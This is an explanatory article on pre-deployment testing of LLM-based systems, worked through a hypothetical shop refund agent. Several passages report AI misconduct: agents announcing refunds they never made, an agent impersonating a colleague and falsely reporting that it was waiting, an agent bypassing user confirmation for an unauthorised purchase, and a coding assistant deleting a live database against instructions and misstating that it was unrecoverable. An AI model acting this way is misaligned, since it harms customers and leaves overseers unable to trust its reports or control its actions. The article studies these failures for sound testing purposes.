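# Testing the limitations of LLM-based systems before deployment

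## What an LLM-based system is and what a test of one consists of

Testing an LLM-based system before deployment means running it on prepared cases to find out what it gets wrong and how often. An LLM-based system is a product that combines a large language model with other software, such as a search component, tools that act on databases, other models, and the code that connects them. Examples include customer-service agents, coding assistants and search engines that write out answers. The whole product needs to be tested because that is what customers use, and a good score for the model alone is weaker evidence that the product works than one might expect.

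A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this loop with a customer-support agent. The loop produces only text, whether that text is an apology or an instruction to refund $40, so other software has to read the instruction and act on it.

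In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) coined the term "compound AI system" for a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, search components or external tools. An LLM-based system is a compound AI system that includes at least one LLM. Such systems were already common. Their colleagues at the data company Databricks found that 60% of businesses' LLM applications used some form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the LLM's input.

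Developers combine models with other parts, even as models improve, for several reasons. One is that doing so can improve results more than further training would. In a hypothetical example from Zaharia and colleagues, tripling a model's training budget raises its success rate on programming contests from 30% to 35%, while a system that draws many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. A model also knows only what its training data contained, so current information, and information that only some users may see, has to come from outside it. Training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a filter can stop an output before it reaches the user. Finally, a single model has a fixed price and quality, and products need many different combinations of the two. Zaharia and colleagues concede that combining parts makes success harder to track, because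 an agent that detects spam may take a different number of steps each time, whereas an ordinary spam filter's mistakes are easy to count.

The surrounding code can matter as much as the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same models on the same 500 software-repair tasks inside two different sets of surrounding code. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the first and 34.9% in the second, while DeepSWE-preview scored three points higher in the second. So a team can't predict how its own product will do by applying a standard correction to a model's published score.

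### A refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses a refund agent to handle 10,000 requests a day. All figures about the shop are invented. The system has three main parts: a retriever, which searches the shop's policy pages and passes on the relevant passages; an LLM, which decides what to do; and a tool that issues refunds through the shop's payment provider. The system counts as an agent because the LLM chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. It can refund, refuse, ask the customer a question or hand the case to a member of staff.

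A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a $40 refund. The request then goes through a series of interfaces, the points where one part of the system passes its output to the next.

| From | To | What passes across | In the lamp case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Retriever | A search query | The customer's message |
| Retriever | LLM | Passages from the policy pages | "Full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery" |
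| Ordinary code | LLM | Instructions, the order record, a list of tools | Order 4417, one lamp, $40, delivered nine days ago |
| LLM | Refund tool | A tool call: text in a fixed format that code can read | Refund order 4417, amount $40 |
| Refund tool | LLM | A result or an error message | "Accepted", with a reference number |
| LLM | Customer | A reply | "Your refund has been issued" |

Most of what crosses these interfaces is text, and small differences in it can have large effects. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a tool call to look up an order and one to escalate the case to a person differ by a few tokens but start different business processes. At the shop's volume, a fault in one request in a thousand affects ten customers a day.

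### The vocabulary of a test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the standard terms in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). These terms all apply to the lamp example.

A *task* is one test case with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success. Here the inputs are the customer's message, the order record and the policy pages. The criterion is that exactly one refund of $40 exists against order 4417 and that nothing else has changed. A *trial* is one attempt by the system at that task. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The *outcome* is the state of the world after the trial. A *grader*, which may be code, a person or another LLM, decides whether the trial succeeded.

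The *test harness* is the software that runs the tests. It sets up a test copy of the shop, sends in the message, records the transcript, calls the graders and adds up the results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the agent harness, the code that lets a model act as an agent. The agent harness is part of the product, and testing an agent means testing that code and the model together.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks on this pattern, refunds among them. Every trial starts from the same reset database, and every task carries a list of checks on the result. Each check *c* gives 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the verdict *V* is their product:

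V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

For the lamp, c₁ might be that a $40 refund exists for order 4417, c₂ that there is only one, and c₃ that no other order has changed. An agent that refunds the lamp and also cancels the customer's next delivery scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. An agent scores 1 if the final records meet all three conditions, whatever steps it took.

### Why the transcript is no proof

Suppose the transcript ends with "Your refund has been issued". That sentence is a likely continuation of a polite conversation about a refund, whether or not any money moved. The LLM may have produced it without calling the tool, after the tool returned an error, or after a successful call with the wrong order number. The customer sees the same words in each case. Engineers call this a silent failure because the system keeps running and its output is plausible but wrong.

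Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined recorded runs of eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks. In the retail tasks, 895 of 4,029 conversations failed, and in 47% of those failures the agent closed by claiming an action that the records did not support. That is roughly one retail conversation in ten. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, which is crude, but human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200. Across all the tasks, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% to 79%, depending on the model.

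Newer models have since replaced most of those, but the problem remains. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 among others, and the best model on their retail tasks succeeded in 82% of trials. Most failures began with a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked. In about a tenth of failures, averaged across models, the agent changed the records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success.

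A grader therefore has to look at the payment records, and it matters which ones, because the shop's own database can mark a payment "refunded" even if the payment provider has rejected the transfer.

Either the agent's messages or the final outcome can mislead when checked alone. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of simulated calls to voice agents, includes a case in which the agent told a caller that it had cancelled one replacement card and ordered another, although the record showed a single order and no cancellation. The paper also points out that a final snapshot of the database cannot show whether an agent disclosed protected information during the call. Similarly, a refund agent that reads out another customer's address and then refunds the lamp correctly leaves perfect payment records. The earlier *τ-bench* (2024) combined both kinds of evidence in a simple form, comparing the final database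 with the intended one and checking that the agent's messages contained the information the user needed.

### Part tests, end-to-end tests and regression tests

A *part test* examines one part alone, on inputs known to be good. To test the retriever, the tester sends it "my lamp arrived broken" and checks that it returns the damaged-goods rule. To test the LLM, the tester supplies the right rule and order record by hand and checks the resulting tool call. To test the refund tool, the tester sends it a valid call and looks for the entry in the test copy of the payment records. These tests are quick, and a failure shows which part is faulty.

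An *end-to-end test* covers everything from the customer's message to the outcome. Only this kind of test shows whether the customer would have got the right refund, but when it fails, it doesn't show which part caused the failure. The shop needs both end-to-end tests and tests of the individual parts, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail together, often at an interface.

Tests also differ in purpose. Some measure what the system can do, such as whether the agent can work out a partial refund for one item of a three-item bundle bought with a voucher. Anthropic calls these *capability evals* and advises starting with tasks on which the agent mostly fails, so that there is room to improve. *Regression tests* check whether the system still does what it did before, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. A score of 60% may be good progress on the voucher tasks, but on plain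 broken-lamp requests it means that something has stopped working and the release should wait. As the agent masters the voucher tasks, they can move into the regression set.

Regression tests are worth running after every change, including those made outside the engineering team. For example, a colleague may reword a policy page, or the provider may update the model.

### Why the same request can end differently

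A tester who runs the lamp task twice may get two different outcomes. The most obvious cause is sampling, in which the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In a toy calculation by Hydari and Iqbal, an agent facing a refund request looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates to a person with 20%, asks a question with 14% and refuses with 2%. A setting called temperature controls how spread out these probabilities are. Halving the temperature in their example raises the probability of a lookup to 87%, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. Other variation comes from outside the model. An order's status may change between two runs, the retriever may return different passages, or a tool may time out and trigger a retry.

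An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens therefore depend on how busy the server is. In the company's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 runs matched completely, but the server ran more slowly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) confirmed the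 cause on a small model in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. Increasing the batch size from one to 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, all where the two leading scores were almost tied.

In an agent, one changed token can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything after it. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times at temperature zero on the same 500 tasks, its success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. One successful trial of the lamp task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed with the next customer who has a broken lamp, so testers run each task several times and record how often the agent succeeds.

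## Why a system can fail when each of its parts passes its tests

A person testing a model sends it a prompt and checks the text it returns. Testing the refund agent takes more work, because what happens to the customer also depends on the rest of the system.

| | Testing a model | Testing the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under test | One version of the model | The model version together with the prompts, the index of policy pages, the tools and the code that joins them |
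| Success | The right text | One $40 refund in the payment records and no other change |
| Errors | A wrong answer goes no further | A wrong passage from the retriever becomes part of the LLM's input, and a wrong tool call moves money |
| Source of a failure | The model | Any part, or any interface between two parts |

The index is the copy of the policy pages that the retriever searches. A test result applies to one configuration of the whole system. If the shop rewrites a prompt, rebuilds the index or moves to a newer model, it has a different system, and the old results are only a guide to how the new one will behave.

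For the same reason, a model's benchmark score does not carry over to a product built on it, as Devstral-2's results in two sets of surrounding code showed. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) points out that most benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning on a fixed set of questions. They provide little evidence of whether a system gives stable answers, keeps working after a model update or fits the work around it. Several of Vinay's fifteen failure modes have little to do with the model's capability. A model can follow its instructions and still break a business rule, for example by refunding a voucher in cash. To save money, a company may send some requests to a smaller model, and the larger model's published score does not apply to those requests.

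Many failures start outside the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures reported by users of three families of open models. They traced 45.7% to the computing environment and 25.4% to the user's configuration. These users ran the models on their own machines, though, and 61% of the failures were crashes, which a tester would notice at once.

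Sometimes every part works as designed and the customer still gets the wrong result. Suppose the refund tool reports an error when the payment provider takes longer than ten seconds, and one day the provider takes twelve to process a $40 refund. The LLM receives the error and hands the case to a member of staff, who follows the rules and sends the customer $40 by bank transfer. The original refund also goes through, so the customer receives $80. Because interactions like this can cause accidents, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

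### Multiplying the success rates

The usual way to estimate a system's reliability from its parts is to multiply. Suppose four parts handle each of the shop's requests: the retriever, the code that fetches the order record, the LLM and the refund tool. In part tests, each succeeds 95% of the time (an invented figure, like the shop's others). If a request succeeds only when all four parts do, and one part's failures have nothing to do with another's, the system's success rate is

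0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.8145

or about 81%. Roughly 1,855 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests would go wrong. In general, *n* parts that each succeed with probability *p* give *pⁿ*, so ten parts at 95% give 60% and twenty give 36%. Working backwards, a four-part system needs parts that succeed 98.7% of the time if the whole is to reach 95%.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that any one failure makes the whole request fail, and that each part performs as well in the system as it did in its own test. None of these assumptions is quite true of an LLM-based system. The table shows how much the result changes when only one thing changes.

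| What changes | System's success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| The parts' failures all fall on the same tenth of requests | 91% |
| The LLM succeeds only 85% of the time on what the retriever really sends | 73% |
| Later parts repair one error in three | 87% |
| The shop adds a second retriever that fails independently of the first | 86% |

Failures tend to coincide because some requests are hard for every part. Suppose a tenth of customers write long messages about several orders, and each of four parts independently handles half of those messages correctly and never fails on other messages. Each part succeeds 95% of the time, but the system succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁴ of requests, or 91%. Failures that coincide spoil fewer requests than failures scattered across different ones, but they affect the same people. In this example, customers who write long messages get the wrong result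 94% of the time.

If a system needs all four of its parts to succeed, and each part succeeds 95% of the time, the system succeeds between 80% and 95% of the time. The rate is 80% if no two parts ever fail on the same request, and 95% if they always fail together. If the parts fail independently, the rate is about 81%, which is close to the worst case.

The system can do worse than 80% only if its parts perform worse together than they did alone. This can easily happen, because each part is tested on input known to be good. The LLM may choose the right action 95% of the time when a tester gives it only the damaged-goods rule, but 85% of the time when the retriever sends that rule along with nine others. The retriever still passes its test, because it found the rule. Messages in the wrong format can also make the system fail. *MASLab* (2025) includes an unusually bad case in which 57% of one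 multi-agent method's failures on mathematics problems came from wrongly formatted text, which left the system with no final answer. The model was small, and newer models follow formats better.

Testing parts on bad input as well as good makes the results a better guide to how the whole system will behave. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in question-answering systems made of several LLM agents. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements to predict how strongly the final answer would respond. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual responses, against 0.47 for a direct regression. Because they only cover how much an answer's content changes, a tester would still need to find out how often the task fails.

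### Recovery and spare parts

A later part may detect an error and repair it. If later parts repaired a third of errors, each part's effective failure rate would fall from 5% to 3.3%, which gives the 87% in the table. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a similar recovery rate for agents working on websites, which recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors, usually in a couple of steps.

Agents' recovery rate varies a good deal with the kind of error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of the malformed tool calls caused by computing faults in their models, by noticing that nothing had changed or by comparing the call with the tool's description. A test of the model alone would have counted every malformed call as a final failure. The agents never recovered when a fault made the model repeat one token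 until it reached its output limit.

Whether a model recovers from an error also depends on where the error appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) placed a temporary error, which a retry may fix, inside the tool's message. Five of six small open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Placing the same error elsewhere, such as in a new user message, is a design choice that testing the model or the tool separately would not cover.

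Retrying a request can carry out the same action twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same key to every copy of a request, so that the receiver can discard duplicates. An LLM writes the request afresh each time, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a key derived from the wording may then change. On an order with several items, the shop could pay the same refund twice.

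Redundancy can also raise the system's success rate. With two retrievers, the LLM lacks the damaged-goods rule only if both miss it. If they fail independently, that happens in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 400, and the system's success rate rises from 81% to 86%. But two retrievers that search the same outdated index will miss the same rules, so the rate stays at 81%. Groups of agents can lose their independence while they work. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared.

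### A study of 150 incidents

Companies rarely publish their failures, so evidence from working products is scarce. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incident reports. Ninety-seven came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of twelve open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building LLM-based systems. The other 53 were anonymised company reports from January 2024 to December 2025. They included an incident if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

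Two researchers separately coded where each incident began, how it spread and how people detected it. They identified 23 failure modes in five categories. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Typical example |
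|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | The index goes stale after a change of model or data |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | The LLM invents an answer from irrelevant passages |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up everything that waits for it |
| Orchestration, the code that decides what runs next | 28 | 18.7% | The system retries without end |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Two parts represent the same data differently |

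Almost four in five incidents began outside the LLM's own output. One system kept retrying after a tool returned a malformed message and ran up $2,400 in fees over a weekend. Even the generation failures often had an earlier cause, because an LLM given poor passages tends to make up something coherent from them.

In 51% of the incidents, the system failed silently and kept passing its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The refund agent would receive 42,000 requests in 4.2 days and about 80 in 12 minutes. The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 51%, because the collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

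One company's incident shows how this happens.

1. The system turned every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and stored the embeddings in an index. It did the same to each user's question, and the retriever returned the documents whose embeddings were closest to the question's.
2. A scheduled job rebuilt the index using a different embedding model. Nobody changed the part that embedded the questions, which went on using the old model.
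3. Numbers from the two models were not comparable. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41.
4. The retriever kept returning its usual number of documents, because it always returns the closest ones, however far away they are.
5. The LLM wrote fluent answers based on irrelevant documents.
6. Nine days later a user complained, and engineers started to investigate.

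Each embedding model worked properly, so testing them separately would have found nothing. The system's health checks covered measures such as speed and uptime, which had not changed. A small test across both models would have caught the mistake. If the shop made the same mistake and then ran its regression tests, the query "my lamp arrived broken" would probably fail to retrieve the damaged-goods rule on the first day.

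Paul and Nandy also tested remedies by *fault injection*, deliberately breaking one part to see how the rest responds. They built a system with six parts, designed one fault for each of the 23 failure modes, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy. One remedy was a circuit breaker, which cuts off a part after five failures in 30 seconds and sends the others a fallback response. It reduced the average number of parts a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Strict rules about the data each interface accepts removed 92% of integration failures. Giving each part its own share of memory and connections reduced the proportion of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%.

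Quality gates, which check what passes from one part to the next, caught 73% of silent degradation and typically added about an eighth of a second per request. One gate required the retrieved documents' average similarity to the question to be at least 0.62. The re-indexed system averaged 0.41, which would have triggered the gate immediately.

These percentages come from a single test system running GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024, and the faults came from the same list that the remedies were meant to address. Average recovery time was 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone and 8.4 minutes with three or more remedies, but many teams already use standard retries, which the baseline did not include. The 53 company incident reports came from only a few organisations, and the public reports lean towards LangChain and LlamaIndex. Because nobody counted successful requests,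 the study can show where failures begin but gives no failure rate that a shop could use in its own calculation.

### Errors that pass between agents

Some products divide the work among several agents, which adds interfaces where the agents communicate in ordinary language. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven frameworks for building such systems. They derived 14 failure modes by closely analysing 150 transcripts, then used an LLM to label the failures in a collection of 1,642. Of these failures, 44.2% were system design problems, such as an agent disobeying its task description, repeating a step or losing the conversation history. Another 32.3% arose between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or failing to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% were failures to verify the result.

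The frameworks and models are now old, and the list does not cover every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private, as the shop's agent and a courier's agent would. Some of their failures match none of the 14, such as never finding out that the other agent can do what is needed.

An error can occur long before it is visible in the result. Wang and colleagues had an LLM annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the one-in-three recovery rate on websites, because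 the sample includes only failed runs and so leaves out every run in which an agent recovered.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. None of these steps is a classic model error, and the damage came from their combination.

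A system can fail without any of its agents causing the failure. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding code then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Agreement between agents is not good evidence that they are right, either. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single false claim planted in a team of agents could spread until the agents agreed on it.

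A team can also fail because each agent sticks to its own job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, all running on the same model.

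With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other four models. So a team's behaviour was hard to predict from its model's behaviour, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

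Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a pattern known from human groups in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

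Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to give everyone a written safety specification. All five models were Anthropic's, so the results may not apply as well to other models. Because the two goals conflicted, a low safety score also partly reflects a decision to save money, and calling it a failure assumes that the single agent's choice was right.

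The shop could have the same problem if it gave policy questions to one agent and payments to another. When a customer reports a fifth broken lamp in one month, the policy agent correctly finds that damaged goods qualify for a refund, and the payments agent correctly issues it, but neither agent is assigned to check the four earlier reports.

### When an extra part helps

More parts do not always mean more failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. It reported an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These two figures have been quoted more widely than they should be. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for instance,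 quotes them beside a theorem about the probability of failure.

Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from transcripts to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents already failed on 53% of tasks on average, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. For whole tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio of error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, and 37.0% for independent agents whose outputs nobody compared.

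Results on individual tasks differed widely from these averages. In financial analysis, a coordinated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could research news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, the same structure cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. But each team had to share one agent's budget, so a company willing to spend more might get better results.

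Multiplying the parts' success rates does not predict the system's success rate when later parts can redo the work of earlier ones. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three LLM calls in a row answer 283 logic questions, with the second and third able to change the answer they received. GPT-4o alone got 67.5% right. Multiplying that rate across three parts gives 31%, but the pipeline scored 71.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 84.5% alone and 81.3% in the same pipeline. With so few questions, differences of three or four points could be chance, but the gap between 31% and 71.5% is too large for chance to explain.

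Barrak also recorded how often a later call repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. The balance between the two decides whether a checker is worth adding. Let *q* be the share of results that are wrong before the check, *r* the share of wrong results that the checker repairs, and *h* the share of right results that it spoils. Then

success after the check = (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*) + *q* × *r*

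and the checker helps only if *q* × *r* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *h*. Suppose the shop adds an LLM that reviews each refund decision, repairs half of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. If the system was succeeding 81% of the time, the checker raises that to 89%. If the system was succeeding 99% of the time, the same checker lowers it to 97.5%, because it now has few errors to repair and many correct decisions to spoil.

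A checker's repair rate also depends on the evidence it uses. An LLM that reads the same wrong policy passage as the refund agent will probably approve the same wrong refund. Code that compares the refund with the order record uses separate evidence and rarely overturns a correct decision. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the controls that could have addressed most of the errors included independent judges that read the neglected evidence and fresh checks of the agent's assumptions against the outside world. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In the others, the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

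## Deciding what to test and which limitations can be given a number

Customers can word a refund request in endless ways, and every test takes time and money, so the shop has to choose which requests to test. It also has to decide what result would be good enough to release the agent. Both decisions are easier to make honestly before anyone has seen a result.

### Where testing matters most

Testing matters most when nobody checks the system's output before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the output, from automation, where the output is final. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful because the programmer discards the bad suggestions, but a customer-service agent with the same accuracy mishandles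 one customer in ten.

This assumes that staff have time to review each decision properly and that the agent can't skip the review. If the shop's staff spent ten seconds approving each decision, 10,000 requests a day would take them about 28 hours of work, and ten seconds is barely long enough to open the order record. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

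Actions that nobody can undo also call for more testing. In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a user's live database of real records despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant told the user, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. An agent's account of what is reversible is therefore poor evidence, and the tester should try the recovery procedure separately. The shop could in theory reverse a mistaken $40 refund, but recovering the money from the customer would rarely be worth the effort.

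Some errors are hard for users to notice. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's chatbot for business owners was telling them they could do illegal things, such as take a share of their workers' tips. The owners were asking because they didn't know the law, so they were unlikely to spot the mistake.

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger travelling after a death in the family to buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy ruled out such claims, and the passenger learned this only when the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Researchers at Princeton University cite the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.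 This slightly overstates the ruling's legal weight, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used an LLM.

Finally, even a low error rate produces many errors at high volume. An error in 1% of the shop's requests affects 100 customers a day. An error in one request in 100,000 happens about every ten days. An employee who handled 50 requests a day with that same error rate would make one mistake in about eight years.

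The refund agent meets all four conditions. A tool that only drafted replies for staff to edit would handle the same volume but meet few of the other conditions, so the shop could reasonably test it less.

### Listing failures and rating their severity

A team can list possible failures by following a request through the system and asking, at each interface, what would happen if the data passed across were missing, wrong, late, duplicated or meant for somebody else. A missing policy passage could lead to a wrong refusal, a duplicated tool call could cause a double refund, and an order record meant for somebody else could breach that person's privacy. Staff who handle refunds can add cases that engineers would not think of, and old complaints can supply more. The team should also include foreseeable misuse, such as customers claiming damage that never happened.

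The next step is to rate each failure by its consequences. The shop's list might begin like this, with invented ratings:

| Failure | Who would notice | Can the shop put it right? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hands a simple request to staff | Staff, the same day | There is nothing to put right | Low |
| The agent refuses a refund that the policy allows | The customer, if they know the policy | Yes, if they complain | Medium |
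| The agent announces a refund that it did not make | The customer, some days later | Yes | Medium |
| The agent pays the wrong amount or pays twice | Possibly nobody, if the customer gains | Rarely | Medium |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Possibly nobody | No | High |

Rabanser and colleagues turn such ratings into a score. They define a set of rules, such as making no unauthorised payments, and have an LLM judge find the tasks in which the agent broke one. Each of those tasks gets the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If *v* is the share of tasks with a violation and *s* is the average weight of those tasks, then

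safety score = 1 − *v* × *s*

An agent that reveals an address in 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Few shops would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good behaviour elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it counts one revealed address the same as four minor violations. The shop would learn more by counting failures separately at each level of severity.

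Ordinary code can make some of the failures impossible, or nearly so. The refund tool can reject any amount above the order total and any second refund for the same item. The code that assembles the LLM's input can leave out every record except the current customer's. Testers can then check a few fixed rules, which is much easier than measuring how often an LLM fails in these ways. Such rules have gaps. For example, a limit inside the refund tool would not have prevented the $80 payment described earlier, because a staff member sent the second $40 by bank transfer.

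### Setting the release thresholds

A *release threshold* is a level of performance or failure, fixed before testing, that the system must meet to be released. The shop sets two, both invented for this example:

- The agent must resolve at least 80% of requests correctly. The customer must get the refund, refusal or answer that the policy calls for, or reach a member of staff when the policy calls for that.
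- The agent must make at most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests. A refund is wrong if it goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment or breaks the policy.

The shop needs both thresholds. An agent that refused every request would never make a wrong refund, but it would fail the first threshold. If 85% of customers were entitled to the refund they asked for, an agent that granted every request would pass the first threshold but make 150 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests.

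The shop should base the thresholds on how many failures it can tolerate. At 10,000 requests a day, the first threshold allows 2,000 to go unresolved, which is tolerable if the agent hands most of them to staff and the shop has enough staff to take them. The second allows ten wrong refunds a day. If each costs $40, that is $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, which the shop can compare with what the agent saves. Neither threshold limits wrong refusals separately, so all 2,000 unresolved requests could be ones the agent wrongly refused. The shop should at least check the number of wrong refusals before relying on a score of 80%.

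Engineers in older fields also set the permitted failure rate according to the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *New Paper*, a post announcing the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy from agents that work unsupervised where the stakes are high. At the shop's volume, that would mean between ten failures a day and one every ten days. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

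The shop needs 99.9% reliability only in avoiding wrong refunds, which are expensive, and accepts 80% for the rest. The limit on wrong refunds may still be harder to meet. The best model's 82% on Li and colleagues' retail tasks would just pass the 80% threshold. But if a tenth of its failures involved an incorrect change to the records, as was the average across their models, about 18 trials in 1,000 would end with a wrong change. Not all of those would be refunds, and the benchmark's tasks differ from the shop's, but the shop's limit allows only 1 wrong refund in 1,000. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise found that models had become better at keeping to rules while financial errors, such as incorrect charges, remained common.

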